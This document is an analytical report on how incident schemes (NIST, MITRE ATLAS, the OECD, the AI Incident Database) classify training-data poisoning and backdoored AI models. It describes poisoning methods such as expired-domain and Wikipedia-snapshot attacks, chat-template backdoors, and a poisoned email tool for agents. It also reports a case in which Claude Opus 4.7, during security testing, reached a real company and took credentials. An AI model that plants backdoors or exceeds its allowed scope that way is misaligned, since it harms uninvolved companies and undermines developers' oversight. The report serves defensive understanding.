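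Under the policy test, it is also an incident if staff skip a hash check that the developer's security rules require, regardless of the buyer's rights. Oddly, a developer with no such rule may have no incident at all.

In Carlini and colleagues' other attack, the policy breached may belong to someone other than the developer. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers use for training. An attacker can predict roughly when an article will be copied and vandalise it just beforehand. Moderators may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles were vulnerable, although they expected editing limits and bans to reduce the figure. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but vandalism breaks its rules, so there is a stronger case for saying that Wikipedia has had an incident than that the developer who later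 trains on the snapshot has.

Poisoning thus no longer requires hacking. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the problem, observing that training data now consists largely of links to other people's servers, which "challenges the classic definition of the corporate cybersecurity perimeter".

### Sabotage by someone with access

An insider does not need to break in either, but insider poisoning meets the legal test more easily. An engineer who plants a backdoor in a dataset acts without lawful authority, because permission to open and edit the data does not cover corrupting it. The stored data also belongs to the developer, so there is no doubt about whose information has changed.

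An engineer's authority can be broad, though. Someone whose job is to choose training data may change it every day, and sabotage can look like poor judgement. The policy test helps because deliberately damaging a company's models will breach almost any acceptable-use policy. ByteDance dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with model training. If the allegation was true, the interference would probably qualify under that test. For contractors who write fine-tuning examples, the answer may depend on whether the developer's security policies cover their work.

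It is harder to classify a case in which a company's management orders a backdoor in its own model. The staff are authorised and break no internal rule, so the company may have no security incident unless the backdoor is illegal. A customer that installs the model in its own systems might well have one, because it never agreed to hidden behaviour that could expose its data.

NIST's taxonomy treats insiders and outsiders alike. Both can have "training data control", and a backdoor gets the same number whoever planted it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss insider threats mainly in connection with backdoors that may be impossible to detect, which make it more important to keep saboteurs out of the supply chain.

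### Contamination without an attacker

Training data can also be corrupted by accident, but Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so the taxonomy has no number for this. Vassilev's slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), make the same distinction between "inherent" risks, such as errors and implementation flaws, and "adversarial" risks, which come from deliberate acts. Other standards cover the inherent risks.

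When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but 1.8 million of those no longer matched the original files, so a hash check would reject them. Websites commonly make innocent changes such as resizing, cropping and re-encoding images, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show an attack.

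While searching for real attacks, the researchers also found one domain whose new owner, a speculator, returned an advertisement for every image request. A model trained on that data would learn to connect the old captions with advertisements, although the speculator probably never thought about AI.

The legal definition does not require an attacker, so accidental contamination can be a security incident without being an attack. If an engineer runs a faulty script that scrambles a dataset's labels, it is arguable whether the incident meets the jeopardy test, because the engineer had authority to run scripts. If the engineer also skipped a required review, the incident meets the policy test.

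A developer may not know at first whether it is dealing with an attack or an accident. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as access logs, domain records or a confession. The developer may therefore have to decide whether to report a security incident long before it knows which number in NIST's index applies, if any.

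### The limits of detection and repair

Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about how well developers can detect poisoning. Filters for training data work better when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data, and tend to miss small, careful attacks. Some tools try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. Most assume a fixed trigger, such as the same patch in every picture, but newer triggers can vary with the input. Researchers have also trained a model to recognise backdoored ones, but this requires training thousands of example models first.

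Researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large language model's training data may be very difficult. One theoretical result shows that no defence can work in general against poisoning aimed at a whole subgroup of inputs. Researchers have also described backdoors that are undetectable in principle, although nobody had shown by early 2025 that they were practical.

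In the slides, Vassilev calls a model's parameters "meaningless to scan", because the numbers alone do not show how the model behaves. In the same slides, he recommends scanning downloaded models before use. These statements are compatible if the scan is for malicious code hidden in the model's file, which is a separate danger from learned behaviour.

Repairing a poisoned model is no easier. Once a developer has found a backdoor, it can remove parts of the model, fine-tune it on clean data or retrain it. Vassilev and colleagues note that some backdoors survive fine-tuning and safety training, and the 2026 experiments gave mixed results. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by voting, so a few poisoned examples can influence only a few votes. This is hard to do with models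 that cost millions of dollars to train.

This makes it hard to say when a poisoning incident is over. After an ordinary break-in, a security team can often restore a clean backup. A poisoned model may never have had a clean version, and failing to find a backdoor does not prove there isn't one. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that application builders treat models as untrusted components and limit the damage a bad output can do. In June 2026, NIST also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security (NIST, 2026). A developer may therefore have to keep monitoring a model long after formally closing the incident.

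## How does MITRE ATLAS separate incidents from exercises?

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels each of its case studies an Incident or an Exercise, depending mostly on who carried out the attack. A case is an Incident if the attackers were hostile or unknown, and an Exercise if they were researchers trying to show that the attack was possible. Neither label requires harm, so an ATLAS Incident may not be a security incident in the legal sense or an AI incident as the OECD defines it, although one event can be all three.

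The July 2026 release holds 68 case studies, of which 18 are Incidents and 50 are Exercises.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system ("Initial Access") or keeping access to it ("Persistence"). The July release has 16 tactics. A technique is a way to achieve a tactic's goal. A case study describes one attack or test and breaks it down into techniques.

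ATLAS includes ordinary hacking techniques, so it can describe more of a poisoning attack than NIST's taxonomy. For example, NIST's index has no number for the stolen password, which ATLAS covers under its technique Valid Accounts.

MITRE defines Training Data Poisoning, technique AML.T0020, as manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model to influence its behavior. Attackers may add, remove or change examples, alter labels, or interfere with how a developer collects data or feedback. Interference with data collection is broad enough to cover planting text on public web pages. The definition also fits an insider, although MITRE writes of attackers "gaining access" to a training pipeline and an insider already has access.

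In ATLAS, someone who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public site has used the technique Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. A separate technique, Training Data Poisoning, applies once a victim trains on the dataset.

ATLAS also uses the word "poisoning" for attacks that involve no training. In RAG Poisoning, the attacker plants false documents where a finished model will look things up. In the Incident "Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration", an attacker published a tool that let AI agents send email, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then added code that sent the attacker a copy of every message. A search of ATLAS for "poison" will therefore find far more than training-data poisoning.

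### How much evidence there is for a technique

Techniques have their own label, called maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. It has three levels:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
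- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used it against an AI system in a real-world incident.

The definition of Realized suggests what MITRE means by an incident. A threat actor must have used the technique in a real setting. The definition does not mention harm and, unlike those of the two lower levels, does not require the technique to have worked.

| Technique | Number | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
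| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | AML.T0115.001 | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Demonstrated |

The first two ratings are hard to reconcile. MITRE says that attackers can poison a model by changing its parameters directly or by training it on poisoned data. A real attacker who poisons a model's training data has therefore also poisoned the model once it learns from that data, and both techniques should be rated Realized. Microsoft's chatbot Tay seems to be such a case. The ratings may differ because MITRE reserves Poison AI Model for attackers who produce the poisoned model themselves.

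ATLAS rates publishing a poisoned model as Realized, but publishing a poisoned dataset as only Demonstrated. The higher rating may come from models that carry malicious code, because MITRE's definition covers those as well as models with bad behaviour in their parameters. In one Incident, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, that gave an attacker control of the user's computer as soon as the user loaded them. The malware was in the model files and did not involve training.

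A rating covers a whole technique, so Realized does not mean that every version of the attack has happened. Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor falls under AML.T0020, but if MITRE rated it separately, it would be only Feasible because it is a laboratory result. Similarly, MITRE lists Insert Backdoor Trigger only for predictive AI, although Hu and colleagues have since triggered backdoors in language models with ordinary text.

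Defenders use ATLAS's maturity ratings to set priorities. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity. A security team that filters for Realized techniques will see Training Data Poisoning but miss Poison AI Model, even though poisoning the training data is a common way to poison a model.

### The poisoning cases

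The following case studies have the most to do with poisoned data or altered models.

| Case | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident | Twitter users fed a chatbot abusive messages, and it began to produce its own |
| VirusTotal | Incident | Someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware family |
| Clearview AI | Incident | Researchers got into a code repository and could have gone on to tamper with a model |
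| Android apps | Exercise | Researchers found 54 apps whose models an attacker could backdoor |
| PoisonGPT | Exercise | Researchers published a language model that they had altered to give a false fact |
| Container registries | Exercise | Researchers found over 1,000 AI models in exposed private software stores, most of which also let outsiders change the contents |
| Split-view poisoning | Exercise | Researchers showed that an attacker could buy expired domains and swap the pictures in datasets |
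| GGUF templates | Exercise | Researchers hid a backdoor in a file that accompanies a model |

Only the Tay (2016) and VirusTotal (2020) cases involve someone other than a researcher feeding bad data to a real system. MITRE had 33 case studies in September 2025 and has since added 35. Eight of the new ones are Incidents, which concern stolen accounts, deepfakes, malware, AI agents and model copying, and none of them involves training-data poisoning.

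This could mean that attackers rarely poison training data because they have easier methods. It could also mean that developers don't notice poisoning, or notice it and don't disclose it. ATLAS can't settle the question because it collects examples and doesn't measure how often each attack happens.

#### VirusTotal

In the case that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time through VirusTotal, where security companies share them.

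The researchers found that the samples contained equivalent text, had code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and had the same compile time, the moment when source code is turned into a working program. Somebody had run one original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code so that each copy looks different. Some of the copies did not run, but security tools still classified them as the same ransomware.

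This can poison a detector because security companies train detectors on shared samples. A detector trained on hundreds of broken files labelled as ransomware may learn to recognise features of those files and become worse at telling the real ransomware from harmless files.

There is good evidence that data was manipulated, but little about who did it, why, or what effect it had. MITRE lists the attacker as "Unknown", and its summary does not identify a detector that got worse or a person who lost anything. The motive is also unknown. If a researcher admitted to having done it as a test, MITRE would presumably have to change the label to Exercise, even though the files and their effects would be the same.

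#### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model that others had trained so that it returned a false fact. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, which MITRE calls the largest public model hub, to show how easily a bad model could enter the supply chain. Because the researchers edited a finished model, this is closer to what NIST calls model poisoning than to training-data poisoning.

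MITRE classes PoisonGPT as an Exercise, even though the altered model was publicly available on Hugging Face, where users could have downloaded it and spread its misinformation. MITRE lists Hugging Face's users as the target. It classes the malicious models that ReversingLabs found on the same site as an Incident. Those models had more dangerous contents, but PoisonGPT's Exercise label is easier to explain by its researchers' intention to warn people.

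#### A backdoor without poisoned data

The GGUF case, from 2026, shows that a backdoor can work without poisoned training data or altered parameters. GGUF is a file format that can hold a language model's parameters together with a chat template, a script that arranges the developer's instructions and the user's message into the text the model receives. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe put the backdoor in the template. The backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears, then changes what the model or agent does.

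MITRE notes that this can evade defences that inspect only text from outside. Checking the training data would not find it either. The result could look exactly like a poisoned model to a user, so an investigator should examine the template before concluding that the data is the cause.

### What makes a case an Incident?

The data file gives each case's type as a single word. The best guide to what that word means is how MITRE has applied it, especially in two entries.

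The first concerns Clearview AI, whose face recognition tool searches publicly available photographs for matches. The company had protected its source code repository with a password, but its settings let anyone register an account. An outside researcher got in and found working credentials, keys to cloud storage holding about 70,000 video samples, and copies of the company's applications. MITRE adds that a "bad actor" with access to the training data could make the model misclassify whatever they chose, though nobody is known to have done so.

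MITRE labels the Clearview entry an Incident, but it otherwise looks like an Exercise. MITRE lists researchers at the security company spiderSilk as the actor. In the other 17 Incidents, the actor is unknown, a criminal, a state-backed group, a rival company or a crowd of hostile users. Those 17 entries also name a separate reporter, the organisation that revealed the attack. The Clearview entry has no reporter because the researchers who got in also found the problem.

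MITRE has treated similar cases differently since then. In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. He obtained passwords and keys for other services and in at least one case gained full control of the software container in which the assistant ran. The facts are very similar to Clearview's, and the intrusion went further, but MITRE labelled the case an Exercise. Clearview was among the first entries in ATLAS, in October 2020, and MITRE may have used the label "Incident" more loosely then.

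The second odd entry concerns Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. On 13 July 2025, the GitHub user lkmanka58 used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete programmers' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July and acknowledged the problem on 23 July. By 25 July, it had withdrawn that version and published a clean one.

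The planted code contained a syntax error and never ran successfully. According to Amazon, it affected no services or customers. MITRE still calls it an Incident, and it was very probably a security incident under American law too, because an outsider had altered Amazon's software without authority. The attack did not involve training data.

In another ClawdBot case, the same researcher published a poisoned add-on for the assistant, and 16 people downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. It made their assistants run a command that contacted his server, which he used only to warn them. MITRE labels this case an Exercise even though the unwanted code ran on strangers' computers, but it labels the case in which hostile code failed on every computer an Incident. If MITRE sorted cases by their effects, it would have labelled them the other way round.

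Two other Incidents also involve attacks that failed wholly or in part:

- Check Point Research found a piece of malware containing a message meant to persuade AI malware detectors that it was safe. The message did not work on the models the researchers tested, and the malware itself appeared unfinished.
- Norton's researchers found phishing pages with altered brand logos. The logos fooled one image-recognition model, but other parts of the same detection system caught the pages.

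### The place of harm

Harm can't be the test for an Incident, because ATLAS gives that label to failed attacks as well as to very harmful ones. In one harmful Incident, a man used wigs and stolen identities to get past an automated identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In another, two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition system and took $77 million.

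MITRE records harm elsewhere, as a technique called External Harms, because attackers may use a compromised system to hurt people outside it. It divides the technique into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, and the theft of AI intellectual property. Reputational Harm is rated only Demonstrated, so MITRE can include a harm technique, like any other, based on a test with no real victim.

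This suits a catalogue for defenders, who can learn as much from an attack that failed because of a typing mistake as from one that worked. But it is a poor basis for counting injuries. A count of "18 AI incidents" from ATLAS would include attacks that hurt nobody and leave out every accident, because ATLAS covers only what attackers do.

An Exercise can also be a security incident in the legal sense. In 2023, a man tested MathGPT, a public website that used a language model to solve maths problems. He tricked it into revealing its secret key for the model and carried out a denial-of-service attack, then told the developers. This jeopardised both confidentiality and availability, and good intentions alone would not have given him lawful authority to do it. MITRE labels the case an Exercise, although its summary calls it "this incident".

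Whether ATLAS labels a poisoning case an incident or an exercise, the legal test still applies. A company that finds a researcher's poisoned examples in its training data should ask whether the researcher had permission to put them there.

### Confidential reports

MITRE collects more than the public case studies. In September 2024, it launched a website for its AI Incident Sharing initiative (MITRE, 2024). It compares the initiative with two other programmes it runs: CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and ASIAS, through which the aviation community shares safety information.

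Anyone can submit an incident through the public site, according to MITRE. A smaller group of trusted contributors receives the resulting "protected and anonymized" data, which MITRE edits to remove sensitive details and keep the technical ones. SecurityWeek adds that the initiative uses STIX, a standard format that security teams' software can use to exchange information about threats.

Accounts differ slightly on how an organisation joins the group. IT Brew (2024) says organisations get membership in exchange for submitting an incident, while SecurityWeek reports that MITRE will consider them for membership. The second arrangement is safer, because under the first an attacker could submit an invented incident and read everyone else's.

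MITRE says the initiative covers "real world AI incidents" on "operational AI-enabled systems", which works as a rough definition. "Real world" appears to exclude laboratory tests. Nothing in the wording requires harm, although Douglas Robbins of MITRE Labs gave reducing "external harms" as one aim of sharing. "Operational" is harder to apply to poisoning. A backdoor in a released chatbot clearly qualifies, but if a developer finds poisoned data halfway through training, the model is not yet operating. Accepting such reports would still be sensible, because other developers may be about to train on the same data.

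Confidentiality can also make reports of poisoning less useful. Companies are more willing to admit to an attack if MITRE hides their names, but the most useful detail in such a report is often the name of the dataset or website the poison came from. If only one company uses that source, naming it could identify the victim.

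## When does the AI Incident Database accept a poisoning case?

The AI Incident Database accepts a poisoning case as an incident once a poisoned model has harmed or nearly harmed someone. Until then, the case is at most an "AI issue", the database's term for an alleged harm or near harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The attacker's identity does not affect this classification, though it largely decides the label in MITRE ATLAS.

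Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version dates from 1 October. They define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Editors record what public sources allege and do not investigate for themselves, so a record about poisoning is not a finding that poisoning took place.

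### Why there are two tiers

The database opened in November 2020 and at first accepted only incidents. Two years later it held more than 300, along with a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the second tier in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They borrowed the idea from CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and distinguished a known weakness in a web server's software from an event in which the server exposes private data. People should be able to fix the weakness before an exposure happens. The analogy is loose, because CVE lists vulnerabilities and not the attacks that exploit them. It still suits backdoors well, because a dormant backdoor resembles the weakness and the damage it does when triggered resembles the exposure.

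In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues applied the distinction to research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software. They classed the research as "not an incident" because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability.

The lower tier could also encourage companies to come forward. McGregor and colleagues argue that if governments penalise companies that fail to disclose incidents, a tier that does not presume an incident lets a company disclose first and settle the classification later. This would help with poisoning, since a developer may find bad data long before it knows whether anyone was hurt. A developer that finds a backdoor in a model it released a year ago may be unable to tell whether anyone has triggered it, and the words "or be detected" allow an issue to cover both possibilities.

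The database's editors planned to align their definition of an issue with the OECD's definition of a hazard (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD still treats a near miss as a hazard, however, while the database treats near harm as an incident.

### The five questions

Editors ask five questions before accepting an incident:

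1. **Is there a specific event?** A warning that attackers could poison web data fails. A poisoned agent that sent a company's money to a thief on a known date passes.
2. **Is an AI system identifiable?** The source must establish that AI was involved, but the exact model can be unknown.
3. **Did the AI system help cause the event?** It is not enough that an AI company was involved or that someone collected the data for training.
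4. **Was there harm or credible near harm?** Someone or something must have suffered, or nearly suffered, more than an everyday nuisance.
5. **Is there enough evidence?** The basic facts need support from one source or more.

For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system doesn't have to be the only or main cause.

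In a poisoning case, the poisoned data changed the model, and the model's behaviour then led to harm. The but-for test concerns only the second of these causal links. If a backdoored agent deletes a firm's files, the case passes because the files would still exist without the agent, even if nobody knows why the agent deleted them. This second link can also be uncertain. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, and that someone may have destroyed the logs.

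The first link affects how editors describe the case. They need a source for the mechanism before they can attribute a harm to poisoning, and they add a word such as "reportedly" if the source only alleges it. If investigators trace the harm to poisoned data months later, editors can attach the new report to the existing record and rewrite the description. The OECD's monitor is less able to include such late findings because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Editors normally date an incident by when the harm occurred, so the recorded date could be years after the attacker planted the data.

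The third question also rules out most damage to the developer, because the AI system has to help produce the harm. The objection to counting a corrupted model under the OECD definition therefore applies here too, even though Atherton and McGregor count financial loss and damage to intangible property as harm. A tampered dataset that nobody has trained on is an even weaker case, because the guide presumptively excludes stories in which AI is only a "training-data destination".

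An insider sabotage case at ByteDance is difficult to classify. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company confirmed an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. The company said its online operations were unaffected and rumours of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. There was a specific event, and any wasted computing time was a financial loss. But the case probably fails the third question, because the intern caused that loss and no AI system's behaviour seems to have contributed to it.

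### What counts as near harm

For an event to count as near harm, the AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and an external factor must have prevented it. That factor has to be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robot's dangerous behavior is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

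If a developer's routine tests find a backdoor before release, the case meets neither condition and is an issue, not an incident. The tests are a safeguard that worked as designed, and no chain of events had begun because nobody was using the model. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its operators and workflows, so the testing team is part of the system even if the developer argues that it is external to the model.

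Suppose an outsider experimenting with a released model discovers the backdoor by chance. The discovery is external and didn't result from the developer's safeguards. But for attempted attacks, Atherton and McGregor require a real target that had entered a documented chain of events in which harm was credible, so the discovery is near harm only if it interrupts such a chain.

The table applies these rules to a backdoor that makes a company's AI agent send money to a thief.

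| What happens | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests find the backdoor before release | Issue | A safeguard worked, and nobody was in danger |
| An outsider finds it by chance before anyone triggers it | Issue | There was no real target yet |
| The trigger appears, and the agent's own filter blocks the payment | Issue | A built-in safeguard worked as designed |
| The trigger appears, and a bank employee stops the payment | Incident | Someone outside the system prevented the loss |
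| The trigger appears, but the payment fails because the attacker mistyped the account number | Incident | A failed step prevented the loss |
| The thief receives the money | Incident | The company lost money |

The mistyped account number counts as near harm because Atherton and McGregor accept a "failed step" as a reason an attack did no harm. The Amazon Q case in ATLAS, in which a syntax error stopped malicious code from running, might be near harm for the same reason, if there is evidence that the code came close to running on real users' machines.

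A case is harder to label if an engineer who is not running a test happens to notice a live agent behaving oddly and switches it off just before it pays the thief. Near harm is the better label, even though the engineer works for the developer and operators can be part of the system. The engineer noticed the problem by luck rather than through a designed safeguard, so the case is closer to that of the worker who cuts the robot's power.

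A backdoor that is never triggered should stay an issue, because the fourth question applies to every incident and the guide requires credible harm even for an attack that fails. A passage in the same part of the guide could support a broader reading. Atherton and McGregor write that a vulnerability becomes an incident "when attackers use the weakness", and an attacker who plants a backdoor in a commercial model has arguably done that, even if the trigger never appears.

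Under the near-harm rule, two identical attacks can get different labels because one developer had better safeguards. That is reasonable in an archive of harms, but anyone measuring how often attackers try to poison models would have to count issues as well as incidents.

### Exclusions and issues

Atherton and McGregor list several kinds of report that editors should presume are not incidents. Those most relevant to poisoning are:

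- forecasts and thought experiments
- model errors that stay inside testing
- proof-of-concept security demonstrations in which nobody outside suffered harm or came close to it
- routine downtime or degraded performance
- general claims that cannot be broken down into identifiable events

The AI Incident Database classes a paper as an issue if it shows that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. The experiments by Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues would all be issues because none harmed anybody.

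The presumption about degraded performance could also exclude a real attack. The backdoor in the 250-document study made a model produce gibberish. If an attacker planted one like it in a commercial chatbot, thousands of people might get useless answers, and a security team would see an obvious loss of availability. Atherton and McGregor would look for a serious consequence, such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss, and do not treat the number of people affected by an outage as evidence of harm.

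The presumption that a test is not an incident can be overturned if the facts show harm, and tests do sometimes harm outsiders. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page includes an incident from July 2026 in which Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Claude Opus 4.7. The model reportedly reached a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, took credentials and opened a database of production data. This was not poisoning, but the same reasoning would apply if researchers' poisoned data escaped from an experiment and harmed a company's customers. That case would qualify as an incident for the AI Incident Database, while MITRE would probably label it an Exercise because researchers were responsible.

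### Security as one way to describe an incident

Atherton and McGregor offer editors three ways to analyse an event: misuse, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; failure, in which a system does something contrary to its intended task; and security, in which an attacker exploits a weakness involving an AI system. They describe these as "analytical aids" rather than mutually exclusive types of record. A triggered backdoor can therefore be both a security problem and a failure.

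The AI Incident Database already holds events that a security team would also record. In *Incident 1210*, attackers compromised the build process for Nx, a popular tool for programmers, and published malicious versions of it. The malware reportedly used AI coding agents on victims' computers to help steal credentials. In another record, a person reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

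However, the guide contains no test for a security incident in the legal sense. It also has no field that clearly fits a poisoner. The main fields cover the AI system's developer, its deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor list attackers among the possible deployers, which makes sense for someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, but someone who plants text on a web page neither builds the model nor operates it. *Position* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, argues that a case with an attacker requires different information from other incidents.

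### How many poisoning records are there?

Web searches of the AI Incident Database on 6 December 2026 found one record of deliberate training-data manipulation, *Incident 968*, about the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites. Editors filed it as an incident. The searches found no poisoning case filed as an issue and no record of the ByteDance case. They did not cover the database's full list, where record numbers run to at least 1,782, so it may contain other records of manipulation.

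Two other incidents involve bad training data with no known attacker. Both appear on the *Researchers* page of a test copy of the AI Incident Database site, so their status on the live site may differ.

- Incident 1044 is about the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which turned up in scientific papers. Researchers reportedly traced it to a scanning error that merged unrelated words and to a mistranslation between Farsi and English. Language models had learned the phrase and could reproduce it.
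- Incident 729 is about spam and pornographic phrases in the data behind the Chinese tokens of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The description lists what the phrases "could lead to", such as hallucinations, but no actual harm.

The first case is contamination that counts as an AI incident without being an attack, because the error reached the scientific record. The second case looks more like an issue under the 2026 rules. Editors also reclassify old records. They downgraded Incident 21, about chatbots' poor scores in a 2016 language test, because it no longer met the criteria.

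A fuller search would need to distinguish training-data poisoning from other uses of the word "poisoning". *Position* cites record 88 as a case of search engine poisoning, which manipulates search results and need not involve training data. The number of records would also differ from the number of victims. If one backdoored model harms many people in similar ways, editors can treat the later cases as variants of the first incident.

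*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of the database, supports the impression that it holds few poisoning cases. The study covers only attacks on deployed systems, because those are the relevant attacks in the database. Most of the recorded attacks took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. They include tests showing that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Many of these experiments would now be presumptively excluded, so older records may make it seem that attacks on AI have hurt people more often than they have.

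### What MIT's tracker adds

A language model has sorted incidents in the AI Incident Database into categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The database's *MIT* page shows results for 988 incidents, of which 76, or about 8%, fall under "Privacy & Security". That category includes both leaks of personal data and attacks on AI systems. The page gives figures only for the five largest subcategories, which do not include security attacks, so fewer than 76 incidents must be classed as attacks.

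Judging by the figures, each incident seems to get only one main category. A poisoning campaign that spreads propaganda could therefore be counted as disinformation and left out of the security total. Hoffmann's scheme avoids this by allowing several causes for one incident.

The classifier labeled only 22 of the 988 incidents as pre-deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers roughly 1,200 incidents, gives a similar share, 2%. These figures don't measure the share of incidents caused by poisoning or other problems in training, because a poisoned model usually does its harm after release and the classifier may label the case as post-deployment.

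The tracker also classes 51% of incidents as intentional. Few of these necessarily involve an attack on an AI system. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in which people typically use AI against other people. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* reports that the classifier's labels match those of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other, but advises treating the trends as indicative.

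### What never becomes public

Every record in the database needs a public source. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented. The only evidence of poisoning is often inside a private organisation. If a developer reports poisoning to MITRE in confidence, the database's editors still have no public source to use. Atherton and McGregor rank a company's own public disclosure among the best sources, so developers could fill part of this gap by disclosing poisoning publicly.

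Some poisoning cases could already be in the database under another description. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, a category that includes errors, malfunctions and biased output. If poisoned data caused any of them, the record would probably not show it, because journalists can rarely examine a company's training data.

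## What do the four schemes say about the same cases?

The four schemes often label the same poisoning case differently because their labels depend on different facts. MITRE ATLAS classifies a case mainly by who carried out the attack, the OECD and the AI Incident Database by harm, and NIST by the attacker's method. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Pravda network of propaganda websites are the two best-known real cases, but it is uncertain how much, if at all, the attackers changed a model in either one.

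### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning", meaning that Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

MITRE lists Tay as case AML.CS0009, labels it an Incident and classes the attack as training-data poisoning. In MITRE's account, Tay used its conversations as training data, and hostile users exploited this by repeatedly sending offensive messages. They also used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay repeat whatever they typed.

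Sending Tay abusive messages was poisoning if they changed what it had learned, and Tay could then insult people who had done nothing to provoke it. A user who typed an insult after "repeat after me" was instead manipulating a live system, and that command alone would not have changed how Tay treated the next person.

Both methods probably played a part. MITRE describes Tay using offensive language with innocent users, which the command cannot explain. But nobody outside Microsoft can say how much each method contributed. The company blamed a group of users who had exploited a flaw, but its apology did not explain the flaw in detail, as Statt noted in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*. "Poisoning" is a fair label for the case as a whole, but a single offensive tweet is not evidence of it.

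MITRE's entry links to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, which presents the same event quite differently. The editors' description, which has 28 news reports attached, covers the offensive tweets but not the people who provoked them. The newer title on the database's *Taybot* page doesn't mention those people either. The editors list Microsoft as both developer and deployer, and "Twitter Users" as the group harmed, although the attackers were Twitter users too.

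Software also classified the record under the MIT categories as "Exposure to toxic content", with AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. That is reasonable from Microsoft's point of view, but a researcher who filters the database for intentional incidents will miss one of the few real poisoning cases.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The agency found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites.

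The network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, but few people read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, therefore concluded that the network's real audience was probably AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". These figures appear in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

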